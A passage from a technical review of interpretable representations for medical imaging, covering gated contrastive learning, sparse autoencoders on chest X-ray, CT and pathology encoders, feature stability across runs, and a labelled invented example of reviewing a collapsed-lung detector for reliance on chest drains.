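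| Dataset | Consistency, NCL | Consistency, BayesNCL | Probe, NCL | Probe, BayesNCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.82 | 56.50 | 87.80 | 88.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.91 | 22.02 | 60.67 | 60.69 |
| ImageNet-100 | 14.93 | 36.14 | 69.63 | 70.44 |

The 142.1% improvement that Cui and colleagues report in their abstract is the relative gain on ImageNet-100. A typical BayesNCL dimension is still far from a class detector, since on average almost two thirds of its active images come from outside its most frequent class. Measured by entropy, its active images are still spread about as widely as an even split over 11 classes, compared with 26 for an average NCL dimension. On CIFAR-10, the relative gain in consistency is only 5%.

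With the gate, probe accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and training on ImageNet-100 took 219 minutes instead of 194. The accuracies resemble those that Wang and colleagues measured on the encoder's output, so they probably come from that output too, and would not show how well a classifier performs on the gated vector. For image retrieval, Cui and colleagues selected 256 of the 2,048 dimensions. With these dimensions, 13.1% of the five nearest images on ImageNet-100 shared the query's class, compared with 12.6% for NCL.

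Part of the gain in consistency could come from dimensions that are active on fewer images. In BayesNCL, the rank correlation between activation frequency and consistency ranged from −0.79 to −0.95, so rarely active dimensions still had the best scores. The paper reports an activation ratio, which appears to be the share of dimensions that are ever active, but not the number of images that activate each dimension. Without those counts, readers cannot compare the two methods at equal sparsity.

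### Results with other settings

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the settings. Cui and colleagues varied the width of the vector, the size of the encoder and the batch size, with these effects on consistency:

| Dataset and setting | NCL | BayesNCL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 2,048 dimensions (default) | 14.93 | 36.14 | 142% |
| ImageNet-100, 4,096 dimensions | 17.58 | 24.92 | 42% |
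| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 6.39 | 13.40 | 110% |
| CIFAR-100, 256 dimensions (default) | 9.91 | 22.02 | 122% |
| CIFAR-100, 1,024 dimensions | 15.72 | 20.06 | 28% |
| CIFAR-100, batches of 4,096 images | 19.99 | 22.25 | 11% |

BayesNCL scored higher than NCL at every width in the study, but NCL improved steadily as the vector widened, while BayesNCL peaked and then declined. A developer who can use a wide vector would therefore gain less from the gate. The gate settings may also need retuning at each width.

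Larger batches average out some of the variation in the gradients, so the rise in NCL's score from 9.91 to 19.99 fits the conflict explanation. A forward pass on 4,096 images takes 16 times as much computation as one on the usual 256, which Cui and colleagues consider too much, but the computation per image is the same. Their stronger objection is that NCL's probe accuracy fell to 55.0% with the large batch. They do not give BayesNCL's accuracy at that batch size, so the drop may come from the training settings and affect both methods.

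The design of the gate matters at least as much:

| Gate | Consistency, CIFAR-100 | Consistency, ImageNet-100 | Probe, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (NCL) | 9.91 | 14.93 | 69.63 |
| One layer | 26.70 | 40.85 | 69.55 |
| Two layers (default) | 22.02 | 36.14 | 70.44 |
| Three layers | 17.88 | 26.37 | 68.09 |
| Soft gate | 8.54 | 33.15 | 69.87 |

The one-layer gate gave the most consistent dimensions, but its probe accuracy was 0.9 points below the default's. A developer who mainly wants to inspect the representation might prefer it.

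A soft gate multiplies each value by $\alpha_k$ instead of by 0 or 1. It did worse than no gate on CIFAR-100 but kept most of the improvement on ImageNet-100. Cui and colleagues take the CIFAR-100 result as proof that conflicting features must be removed completely, which is too general given the ImageNet-100 result. A version that opened and closed gates partly at random scored 11.66% on ImageNet-100, below NCL. Similar designs differ so much that a developer would need to repeat the comparison on the intended images, preferably with several training runs, since the paper gives no margins of error for consistency.

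### What closes the gates?

BayesNCL's theory credits the penalty with switching common features off. According to its central theorem, a feature stays on only if

$$\gamma\,\pi_k(1-\pi_k) > \lambda \ln\frac{1}{\rho}$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. The left side is the benefit of keeping the feature, and the right side is the penalty for an open gate. As a background approaches a prevalence of 1, the benefit approaches zero and the gate should close.

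The proof includes the KL penalty for an open gate but omits the penalty for a closed one. With the reported prior of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 nats for a fully open gate and 1.61 for a fully closed one. With the ImageNet-100 prior of 0.6, the figures are 0.51 and 0.92. A gate closes once its probability falls to 0.5, where the penalty is much lower than 1.61. But the penalty is lowest when the gate probability equals the prior, and both priors are above 0.5. The penalty alone therefore favours open gates, although Cui and colleagues do not discuss this, and the pressure to close them must come from the contrastive loss.

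Two of the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100 fit this inference. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.00003 to 0.00007 reduced consistency from 22.0% to 10.5%, close to NCL's 9.9%, as one would expect if a stronger penalty held the gates open. The second experiment used priors below 0.5, which do favour closing. At priors of 0.1 to 0.4, consistency was only 5.7% to 7.1%, worse than NCL, and probe accuracy also fell. Measuring how often each gate closes under these settings would test the inference directly.

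The gate can therefore be useful even though the theorem doesn't explain why. But a reviewer can't rely on the theorem to know which features the gate removes. In photographs, Cui and colleagues found suppressed dimensions for foliage, riverbanks, and grids such as wire fences, window blinds and keyboards. They describe these dimensions as having a consistently high gating probability, but in their formula a high probability opens the gate, so a developer who repeats the exercise should check the mask itself.

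### Would the gate discard rare findings?

The theorem's benefit term, $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, is the chance that a feature appears in a positive pair and is absent from a random negative. It is highest, at 0.25, for a feature in half of all images, and falls to 0.0099 for a feature in either 99% or 1% of images. A rule based on this term that switches off the near-universal background would therefore switch off the rare feature too, which matters more in medicine than in photography. This is again an inference from the formula, but Cui and colleagues come close to stating it when their proof mentions that the benefit also vanishes for features they call "extremely rare noise".

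The feature that matters on an X-ray may be a rare one. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a few common abnormalities account for most observations on chest X-rays, while many clinically important ones are rare. Their competition provided about 143,000 training scans and tested models on 30 findings. Models were ranked by mean average precision, which gives every finding equal weight and falls when false alarms outrank true cases. In *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the winning model scored 0.59, compared with about 0.06 for entries that did no better than chance. On six findings for which the models had received no labels, the winner scored 0.43.

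The theorem probably undervalues rare features, because it compares a benefit averaged over all images with the penalty for a gate that is always open. BayesNCL instead sets its gates separately for each image. If an image contains a feature, the chance that a random negative lacks it is $1-\pi_k$, or 0.99 for the rare feature and 0.01 for the common one. By this reasoning, the gate should keep the rare feature and drop the common one. Prevalence weighting also favors the rare feature, giving it a weight of 100.

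The ImageNet-100 results also suggest that the gate does not generally remove features at 1% prevalence. The dataset has 100 classes of about equal size, so a perfect detector for one class would be active on about 1% of images. Consistency more than doubled, which would be unlikely if the gate removed all such dimensions. But many medical findings are much rarer, and Cui and colleagues did not test medical images or classes of unequal size.

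An encoder can lose a rare finding even without a gate. Robinson and colleagues prove, again under idealised assumptions, that for any given feature, an encoder can minimise the InfoNCE loss whether it represents that feature or ignores it. They also trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss were better at predicting colour but worse at predicting shape and texture. Similarly, if the ribs and the edge of the heart are enough to match two views of an X-ray, the encoder may not learn to represent a small nodule. Robinson and colleagues propose a method that is almost the opposite of gating out common features. During training, they alter the embeddings to weaken whichever features the encoder currently uses, so that it has to learn others as well.

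A developer can test the gate with scans of known rare findings. For each finding, they would record how often the gate closes the dimensions that respond to it, and compare average precision with and without the mask. Overall accuracy can't replace these measures, because a classifier that never reports a finding present on 1% of scans is right 99% of the time.

Some rare cases have no label of their own. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that performance on clinically important subsets within a broader label could differ by up to 20%. The developer could cluster the scans within each diagnosis, which could reveal some of these groups, and then check the gates for each cluster.

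### The background is still there

Gating could also remove background information that a later task needs. Cui and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, by training a linear classifier on frozen embeddings to identify the background. The classifier was right 93.38% of the time with BayesNCL and 93.33% with NCL.

Cui and colleagues present this as reassurance that the encoder keeps useful context. For a safety review, the result also means that a classifier can still use the background as a shortcut. According to *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025), backgrounds are deliberately linked to labels in the Waterbirds training photographs, and that link is broken in the test photographs. Cui and colleagues do not report the more informative experiment, which would be to train a classifier to identify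 the bird and measure its accuracy on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

They also don't specify which output the background classifier used. The gate appears to act after the projector, so if they tested the encoder's usual output, the classifier's input was never masked. If they tested the gated output, the open dimensions must still carry enough information to reveal the background. A hospital whose classifier uses the encoder's usual output would have the same problem as with NCL, because the predictions would come from a different vector than the one a reviewer can read.

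Changing the training pairs affects the encoder more directly. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that cuts out the object in a photograph and uses an image generator to paint several new backgrounds around it. Two versions with different backgrounds form a positive pair, so the background no longer helps to match them. The method needs an object with a clear boundary, such as a bird, and many diseases don't have one. If a generator repainted everything outside the lungs on a chest X-ray, it could remove a broken rib or an enlarged heart along with the printed text.

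## Sparse features for large pretrained encoders

Better training pairs, NCL and BayesNCL all change how the encoder learns. A hospital that uses someone else's large encoder usually has neither the images nor the computing power to retrain it. It can instead fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the frozen encoder. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few of the thousands of directions it has learned. This keeps the model the hospital has already tested. Switching to an encoder trained to be sparse from the start would make the embedding itself easier to read, but it would replace that model.

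### How a sparse autoencoder works

In its simplest form, an SAE calculates

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $z$ is a longer list of feature values, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed embedding. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned offsets. Someone who wants to inspect an encoder proceeds as follows:

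1. **Encode.** Run many images through the frozen encoder, and let the SAE calculate a value for every feature.
2. **Keep the strongest features.** Many SAEs keep only the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero. Others add a penalty on the sum of the values to the loss, which pushes most of them to zero.
3. **Reconstruct.** Multiply each remaining value by its feature's direction and add up the results. Training adjusts the SAE to reduce the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.
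4. **Name the features.** Collect the images with the highest values for a feature, and ask a person or a vision-language model what they have in common. Then test whether the name predicts which new images activate the feature.

After rotation, the cat and car embeddings were (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and neither dimension stood for one object. An SAE could learn these two vectors as directions, along with a third, (0, −1), for printed text. For example, a photograph of a large cat and a small car might have an embedding of 0.9 times the cat vector plus 0.1 times the car vector, or (0.57, 0.71). If the offsets are zero and the encoder weights equal the directions, the feature values are 0.9 for the cat, 0.1 for the car and, after the ReLU, 0 for printed text. If the SAE keeps only the strongest feature, the reconstruction is (0.64, 0.64), with a squared error of 0.01.

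The SAE undoes the rotation and represents a two-dimensional embedding with three features, so it can help with both rotation and superposition. But the small car is missing from the features, even though the reconstruction error is tiny. A small nodule on an X-ray could disappear in the same way.

### Naming features on chest X-rays

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) fits an SAE to MedCLIP, a contrastive encoder trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. The SAE expands MedCLIP's 512 dimensions to 8,192 features, of which about 16 are active on a typical image. It reconstructs 98% of the variance in the embeddings, but 30% of its features never activate.

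They first correlated every feature with 14 clinical labels and calculated the entropy of the correlations, which can be at most 3.8 bits. The average was 2.25 bits for the SAE and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own dimensions, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 and 5.2 labels. The difference is small, and they had chosen the SAE's settings to get the best entropy on the same images.

The naming test is more informative. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, proposed a name for each feature from its top images, then used the name to identify which images activated the feature in a set where half did. It was right more than 70% of the time for 21 SAE features with distinct names, but for only two of MedCLIP's dimensions.

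These counts favour the SAE partly because it has 16 times as many dimensions. If Renzulli and colleagues tested every feature that ever activates, 21 is about 0.4% of them, the same share as two out of 512. Their plot of all the accuracies accounts for the number of features and still favours the SAE, although the distributions have similar shapes.

Four of the 21 feature names combine a disease with a device, such as "Diffuse bilateral pulmonary infiltrates with central line placement". A reviewer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the device would need a feature for the device alone. The names might also be wrong, and Renzulli and colleagues say medical experts still need to check them.

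A test on a larger model found a similarly low share of readable features. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports from chest X-rays. Only 288 of the SAE's 16,384 features, or 1.8%, had a name that predicted when the feature was active with an F1 score above 0.75. Another 46% scored below 0.5, which is no better than chance. But one feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes scored 0.96, so an SAE can contain a useful feature even if most are unreadable. The evidence for image encoders is indirect, because these features came from MAIRA-2's language model. The model that named them was also given only text, so some low scores may reflect poor names.

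### Ten features on CT and MRI, and a random control

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) fitted SAEs to DINOv3 and to BiomedParse, a biomedical model that outlines structures a user names in text. Neither encoder is contrastive. The dataset of 909,873 images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans excludes disease, so the classification tasks concern normal anatomy.

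Classifiers using only ten features recovered 87.8% of the dense embeddings' AUC for BiomedParse (about 0.80 versus 0.907) and 82.4% for DINOv3 (about 0.75 versus 0.912). AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

These percentages overstate how much performance the features keep, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and would already "recover" 55%. Measured from that baseline, ten features kept about 73% of BiomedParse's advantage over guessing and 61% of DINOv3's, which is still a lot for so few features. But even with all their features, the best SAEs reached AUCs of only about 0.82 and 0.85, so the sparse features had lost information that the dense embeddings contained.

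Wesp and colleagues also fitted SAEs to a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They tried 32 settings for each encoder. Their monosemanticity score is high when a feature's top ten images show the same few organs.

| Encoder | Variance reconstructed (R²) | AUC from sparse features | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.82 at best | 0.036–0.394 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.85 at best | 0.356–0.714 |
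| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | 0.038–0.202 |

Some SAEs reconstructed the random network's embeddings better than any SAE reconstructed DINOv3's, yet the features of those SAEs were far less useful for classification. An SAE only has to compress its input vectors, whether or not they contain anything useful. Good reconstruction alone is therefore little evidence that the features mean anything.

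BiomedParse's monosemanticity scores overlap with those for random weights, so under some settings its features were no more specific to organs than an untrained network's. DINOv3 did better under every setting, although it isn't a medical model.

MedGemma then named the 100 most organ-specific features of one SAE per encoder, using their top images and scan information such as the imaging plane. In a separate run, it picked the right name from five options for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The test covered only the most organ-specific of up to 8,192 features, and no clinician checked the names. The results suggest that some features correspond closely to anatomy, but they provide no evidence about disease features.

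### Tissue slides: making the SAE part of the classifier

In most of these tests, the SAE describes an encoder without affecting its predictions. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) instead gave the sparse features to the network that grades prostate cancer. Their SAE converts embeddings from the pathology encoder UNI2-h into 2,048 features, about 48 of which are active on each small patch of tissue. Further training with pathologists' outlines of growth patterns, such as cords and cribriform glands (glands full of small holes), linked 69 features to six named patterns.

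Because the grading network sees only the sparse features, setting some of them to zero changes its real input. Zafeiriou and colleagues did this for the features linked to each Gleason pattern, the categories that pathologists use for grading. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features that were equally large and active equally often. The table gives the change in how much tissue the network assigned to each pattern on 100 test slides:

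| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Effect of removing them | Effect of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible name because it shows that the predictions depend on the features. For pattern 4, however, almost half of the assignments remained, so the network must also use unnamed features. Matching the random sets by how strongly their features activate, as well as how often, would make the comparison stricter.

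Using sparse features reduced accuracy only slightly on slides from the original source. A network using them had an average Dice score of 0.728, compared with 0.742 for a network of the same design using dense embeddings. The Dice score measures overlap with reference outlines, and 1 is perfect. On slides from another hospital, the sparse version did better, with 0.658 against 0.623 for pattern 4 and 0.507 against 0.439 for pattern 5, but that test included only 21 patients.

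Despite its readable features, the system was sensitive to the choice of scanner. Its final grades agreed well with two pathologists on Leica scans, with kappa values of 0.80 and 0.75 (1 means perfect agreement), but the values fell to 0.66 and 0.63 on Hamamatsu scans of the same collection.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, used an SAE to find and remove features that encode the scanner. Using images of the same prostate tissue from two scanners, A and B, they trained a linear classifier on 3,840 sparse features to tell the scanners apart. They identified the features that indicated scanner B from the classifier's weights, and set those with the highest weights to zero before training another classifier to predict relapse within five years.

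On four kinds of tissue preparation absent from training, the average AUC was 61.4% with dense embeddings and 60.9% with all the sparse features. Removing 256 features gave 61.0%, and removing 3,500 gave 62.2%. The gain is small, and all three sparse feature sets performed worse than dense embeddings on thin sections. Removing 3,500 features leaves the 340 that most strongly indicate scanner A, so the remaining features may still identify the scanner.

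### Do two SAEs find the same features?

Suppose a hospital records that feature 1,215 stands for fluid in the lungs, then fits a new SAE to the same encoder from a different random starting point. The feature numbers will change, but this matters little if each old feature has a counterpart in the new SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, looked for such counterparts between SAEs trained on language models. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the directions matched as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the SAEs' encoder or decoder directions, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

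SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features, while those trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so one SAE can miss interpretable features that another finds. SAEs with more features generally shared a smaller fraction of them.

Vision encoders have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between matched features for DINOv2. The paper interprets this as roughly half the concepts surviving and half being new, but the average would be the same if every feature matched only loosely, with a similarity near 0.5.

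Two features with similar directions can still be active on different parts of an image. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compared the effects of removing each one, using DINOv2 and the image-text encoder SigLIP. Li removed a feature from one layer, ran the rest of the encoder, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's match from another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

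| Encoder and layer | Features in SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | Not calculated |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 57% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the matches are not due to chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosine similarities above 0.7 still failed, so similar directions are not enough to show that a deletion would have the same effect after refitting. Halving the number of features at layer 11 raised the pass rate from 41% to 70%, so a hospital might reasonably accept fewer features to get more stable ones.

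Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which require every direction to be, or be close to, a weighted average of real embeddings. With this constraint, repeated runs gave much more similar features. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that all those runs had started from the same directions, so they matched perfectly before training. When they started each run from different directions on Pythia 160M, the average distance between runs ended at about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones, so the constraint didn't make the runs converge faster in that test.

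Some of the disagreement may be the rotation problem on a smaller scale. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose's. The features that almost never reappeared still occupied similar subspaces in different runs, as if each SAE had learned different axes for the same space.

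Removing the unstable features hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, which suggests that reviewers could concentrate on the stable ones. But the unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and a low average effect could hide a shortcut that appears on only a few scans. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often, which improved stability without noticeably worsening reconstruction.

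Labels can make the results more stable even if individual features change. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their training seven times, including three runs with newly fitted SAEs. For five of the six growth patterns, the AUC for locating the pattern varied by less than 0.01. For the sixth, comedonecrosis (a sign of dying tumour tissue), it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. This approach helps only with concepts that someone has already labelled.

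### Training CLIP to be sparse

In January 2026, Qin and colleagues at Meta described Sparse CLIP, which needs no SAE. They applied NCL's ReLU after CLIP's final linear map and widened the map's output from 768 to 55,296 dimensions.

In small experiments with 15 million image-text pairs, the ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and widening the output helped only with the ReLU. Other ways of forcing sparsity, such as keeping the 512 largest values, worked less well, perhaps because they restricted the network too much at the start of training. With the ReLU, the dimensions became sparse gradually.

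Qin and colleagues then trained a large version on 2.2 billion pairs. On average, about 365 of its dimensions (0.66%) are active per input. The table compares it with a dense CLIP model of the same basic architecture. All scores are percentages. Zero-shot classification is CLIP's usual method of matching images with class names.

| Test | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, average of six datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 |
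| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Classifying objects inside given boxes | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 |

Classification was about as good as before, but matching images with captions was clearly worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several subjects. If so, the model might accurately represent a large tube on an X-ray but not the pneumonia beside it.

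Sparse CLIP's average Clarity on ImageNet was 0.549, only slightly above an SAE's 0.519. They differed more in how many features were active on at least two images, with 88% of Sparse CLIP's dimensions meeting that threshold compared with 45% of the SAE's features.

The accuracy figures for the SAE and Sparse CLIP come from different networks, so they are not directly comparable. Reconstructing CLIP's vectors with the SAE lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 56.6% on ViT-B/32, while sparse training raised it from 75.1% to 75.6% on the larger ViT-L/14. The 19-point gap between the sparse models therefore mostly reflects the different networks, and the SAE's effect on ViT-B/32 doesn't show what an SAE would do to ViT-L/14. The Clarity comparison appears to use the same SAE, so it has the same weakness.

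Most of Sparse CLIP's dimensions respond to both images and text, which makes them easier to name. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and found which ones activated each dimension most. For many dimensions, the top words matched the top images. One dimension responded to dogs in photographs, drawings and written text. Another responded to British money, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly city names.

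A dimension's name can become outdated during training. One dimension went from representing goatees to representing Ryan Gosling and then David Beckham. A reviewer would need to check the names again after any further training, including fine-tuning on medical images.

### Which route suits a hospital?

| | SAE on the existing encoder | Encoder trained to be sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Training a small network on stored embeddings | Training the whole encoder, with 2.2 billion pairs for Sparse CLIP |
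| Fidelity to the deployed model | Describes that model, except for what the reconstruction misses | No reconstruction, but the deployed model has to be replaced |
| Accuracy | Unchanged if the classifier keeps the dense embeddings; often lower with sparse features | Similar for classification, lower for matching images with captions |
| Stability | Many features change between runs | Not yet measured for Sparse CLIP |

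Qin and colleagues argue that SAEs reduce performance, and that most SAE features for CLIP respond only to images or only to text. A hospital can avoid the loss of accuracy by using the SAE only for inspection, while the classifier still uses the dense embeddings. But the classifier may then rely on information the SAE leaves out.

Small reconstruction errors can matter. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) edited SAE features in models that write chest X-ray reports. Mixing the edited reconstruction into the model's internal vectors made results sharply worse once it was a quarter or more of the mixture. They solved this by adding only the change that the edit caused, which leaves the part that the SAE cannot reconstruct untouched. This is useful for correcting a model, but a shortcut in the unreconstructed part would survive the edit.

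A reviewer can check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has missed information by subtracting its reconstruction from each embedding and training a probe on what remains. If the probe can still detect printed text, the list of SAE features is incomplete.

Sparse training avoids the reconstruction problem because the classifier receives the readable vector itself. However, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that findings about a sparse model don't directly apply to existing dense ones. A hospital that switched to a sparse encoder would have to repeat its clinical tests, and inspecting the new encoder would not explain the old one's errors. Reviewers would also have up to 55,296 dimensions to name, with hundreds active on each image.

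It's also unclear how much of Sparse CLIP's accuracy comes from sparsity. The wider output gives the image encoder 14% more weights, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether this explains the gains. Their small experiments suggest that extra weights alone are not enough, since widening the output without the ReLU did not help.

For a hospital that already has an encoder, the approach of Zafeiriou and colleagues seems the most practical. It trains the classifier on the SAE's features, so the reviewer and the classifier use the same vector and the encoder can stay as it is. The hospital still has to test the new classifier and should store the exact SAE with it, because a refitted SAE may have different features. The evidence so far comes from prostate tissue and an encoder trained without negatives, so accuracy could differ with a contrastive encoder for X-rays.

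Sparse training makes more sense for a developer who already plans to train a new encoder, because it then requires much less extra computation. The uniqueness theorem for NCL gives some reason to hope that two encoders trained this way would learn matching dimensions, but its assumptions may not hold for real images. Before training a full-size model, the developer could train two small ones from different starting points and repeat Li's removal test on their dimensions.

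## Deciding whether an inspected encoder may be used

A hospital that has named an encoder's features doesn't yet know whether the classifier built on them (the head) is safe. The head may not use the features with convincing names, or it may recover a deleted feature from the ones that remain. It may also fail on patients and scanners that the tests didn't cover. The person approving the system therefore needs evidence about the head as well as the encoder.

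### Do the named features drive the predictions?

A name such as "chest drain" links a feature to something in the image. A separate test has to link the feature to the prediction, by changing its value and watching what the head does. Zafeiriou and colleagues did this for prostate grading when they set named features to zero. For a linear head, the calculation is simple. If the score is

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

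where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_j$ its weight and $b$ a constant, then setting feature $j$ to zero changes the score by $-w_j z_j$. For a nonlinear head, the developer has to run the head again with the altered value.

Zero is a normal value for a sparse feature but may be unusual for a dense dimension. In that case, a value from a similar scan without the object is a better replacement. The developer also needs a control, such as removing random sets of similarly active features.

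Changing a feature tests only the head. To test the encoder as well, the developer can erase the object from the image and rerun the whole system. If erasing a drain lowers the score much more than zeroing the drain features does, other features probably carry information about the drain too.

### An invented example: finding collapsed lungs

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital wants software that moves chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung to the front of the queue. A frozen contrastive encoder that keeps its projector turns each scan into 2,048 non-negative features, and a linear head computes a score from them and flags the scan if the score is above zero. Radiologists have labelled 12 features as the edge of a collapsed lung and three as chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat it. A tool that relies on drains would mostly find patients who have already had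 treatment.

The reviewer decides in advance which findings would stop approval. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) likewise recommends setting the study protocol and analysis before testing begins.

| Check | Finding that stops approval | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The head receives the inspected features | The head uses any other vector | Exact versions of the encoder, projector and head |
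| Lung-edge features drive the flags | Removing them matters no more than removing random sets, or less than removing the drain features | Feature names, example images, and results for every set removed |
| The repair removes the drain's effect | The gap in sensitivity between scans with and without drains could exceed 10 percentage points | Old and new heads, and the training data for each |
| The tool works at new hospitals | Sensitivity could be below 75% at any hospital | Scanners, threshold, and counts of detected, missed and rejected scans |
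| The tool works in small groups | Sensitivity could be below 75% in any group it is meant for | Counts for every group, including those too small to judge |

"Could" refers here to the less favourable end of the 95% confidence interval. The reviewer would set similar limits for false alarms.

The tool passes the check on the head's input. It would have failed if the radiologists had named the features of a sparse autoencoder while the head used the original dense embedding.

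On one scan, the lung-edge features add 0.8 to the score and the drain features add 2.7. Everything else, including the constant, subtracts 2.0. The score is 1.5, so the tool flags the scan. Without the drain features, the score would be −1.2 and the tool would miss the collapsed lung.

The reviewer then uses 1,000 scans of collapsed lungs, half with a drain and half without, matched for the size of the collapse. The tool flags 94% of those with a drain and 61% of those without. On the scans with a drain, removing the lung-edge features lowers the share flagged to 81%, while removing the drain features lowers it to 38%. Removing random sets of features leaves it between 90% and 97%. The lung-edge features affect the result, but the drain features affect it more, so the reviewer stops the approval.

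To repair the tool, the developer deletes the three drain features and retrains the head on the same scans. The tool now flags 91% of scans with a drain and 63% of those without, so most of the gap is back. A linear probe can still detect drains from the other 2,045 features, and the new head has learned to do the same, so approval stops again.

Doctors also use chest drains to remove fluid, so the developer can find scans that show a drain but no collapsed lung. The developer retrains the head on data in which drains are equally common in scans with and without a collapsed lung. After retraining, the shares are 85% and 83%. The 2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 7 points, which is within the limit.

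The probe detects drains as well as before, because the encoder's features haven't changed. But the small gap in sensitivity shows that this head no longer relies much on drains. The developer should record the probe result anyway, to warn other teams that use the encoder.

**New hospitals.** The reviewer tests the repaired tool at three hospitals that supplied no training data:

| Hospital | Collapsed lungs flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
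|---|---|---|---|
| A | 132 of 150 | 88% | 82–92% |
| B | 126 of 150 | 84% | 77–89% |
| C | 105 of 150 | 70% | 62–77% |
| All | 363 of 450 | 81% | 77–84% |

The tool would pass on the combined results, but it fails at hospital C. Most of that hospital's scans come from portable machines, which were rare in the training data. The hospital could approve the tool for fixed machines only, provided the tool passes a separate analysis of scans from those machines. If the developer retrains the head using scans from hospital C, the next test needs to use a different hospital, because the tool will have been trained on data from C.

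At hospital B, the tool also rejected 10 of the 150 scans as too blurred to read. The table lists these scans as missed. Excluding them would have raised sensitivity from 84% to 90%. The FDA warns about this effect because a filter for poor images may discard the difficult cases.

**Small groups.** Among patients with emphysema, a lung disease that can make a collapse harder to recognise, the tool flags 18 of 20 collapsed lungs. That is 90%, but the interval runs from 70% to 97%, and the lower limit is too low to approve the tool for this group. The tool may well be good enough, and the same rate in 40 cases would pass, with a lower limit of 77%. Until the tool passes, the hospital can exclude these patients or collect more scans. For much rarer findings, it would probably have to pool cases from many hospitals.

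The hospital would have to repeat the relevant checks if it used a new encoder, head or type of scanner. A factory would have to do the same for a new camera or resizing routine.

### Should approval require an interpretable model?

In the example, readable features helped the reviewer find a fault, but the outcome depended on the measured sensitivity. Researchers disagree about whether a high-stakes model should also have to be interpretable.

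*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that always matched the original model would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor can't tell which patient that is. Rudin also rejects the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. One proposed interpretable design for images compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures.

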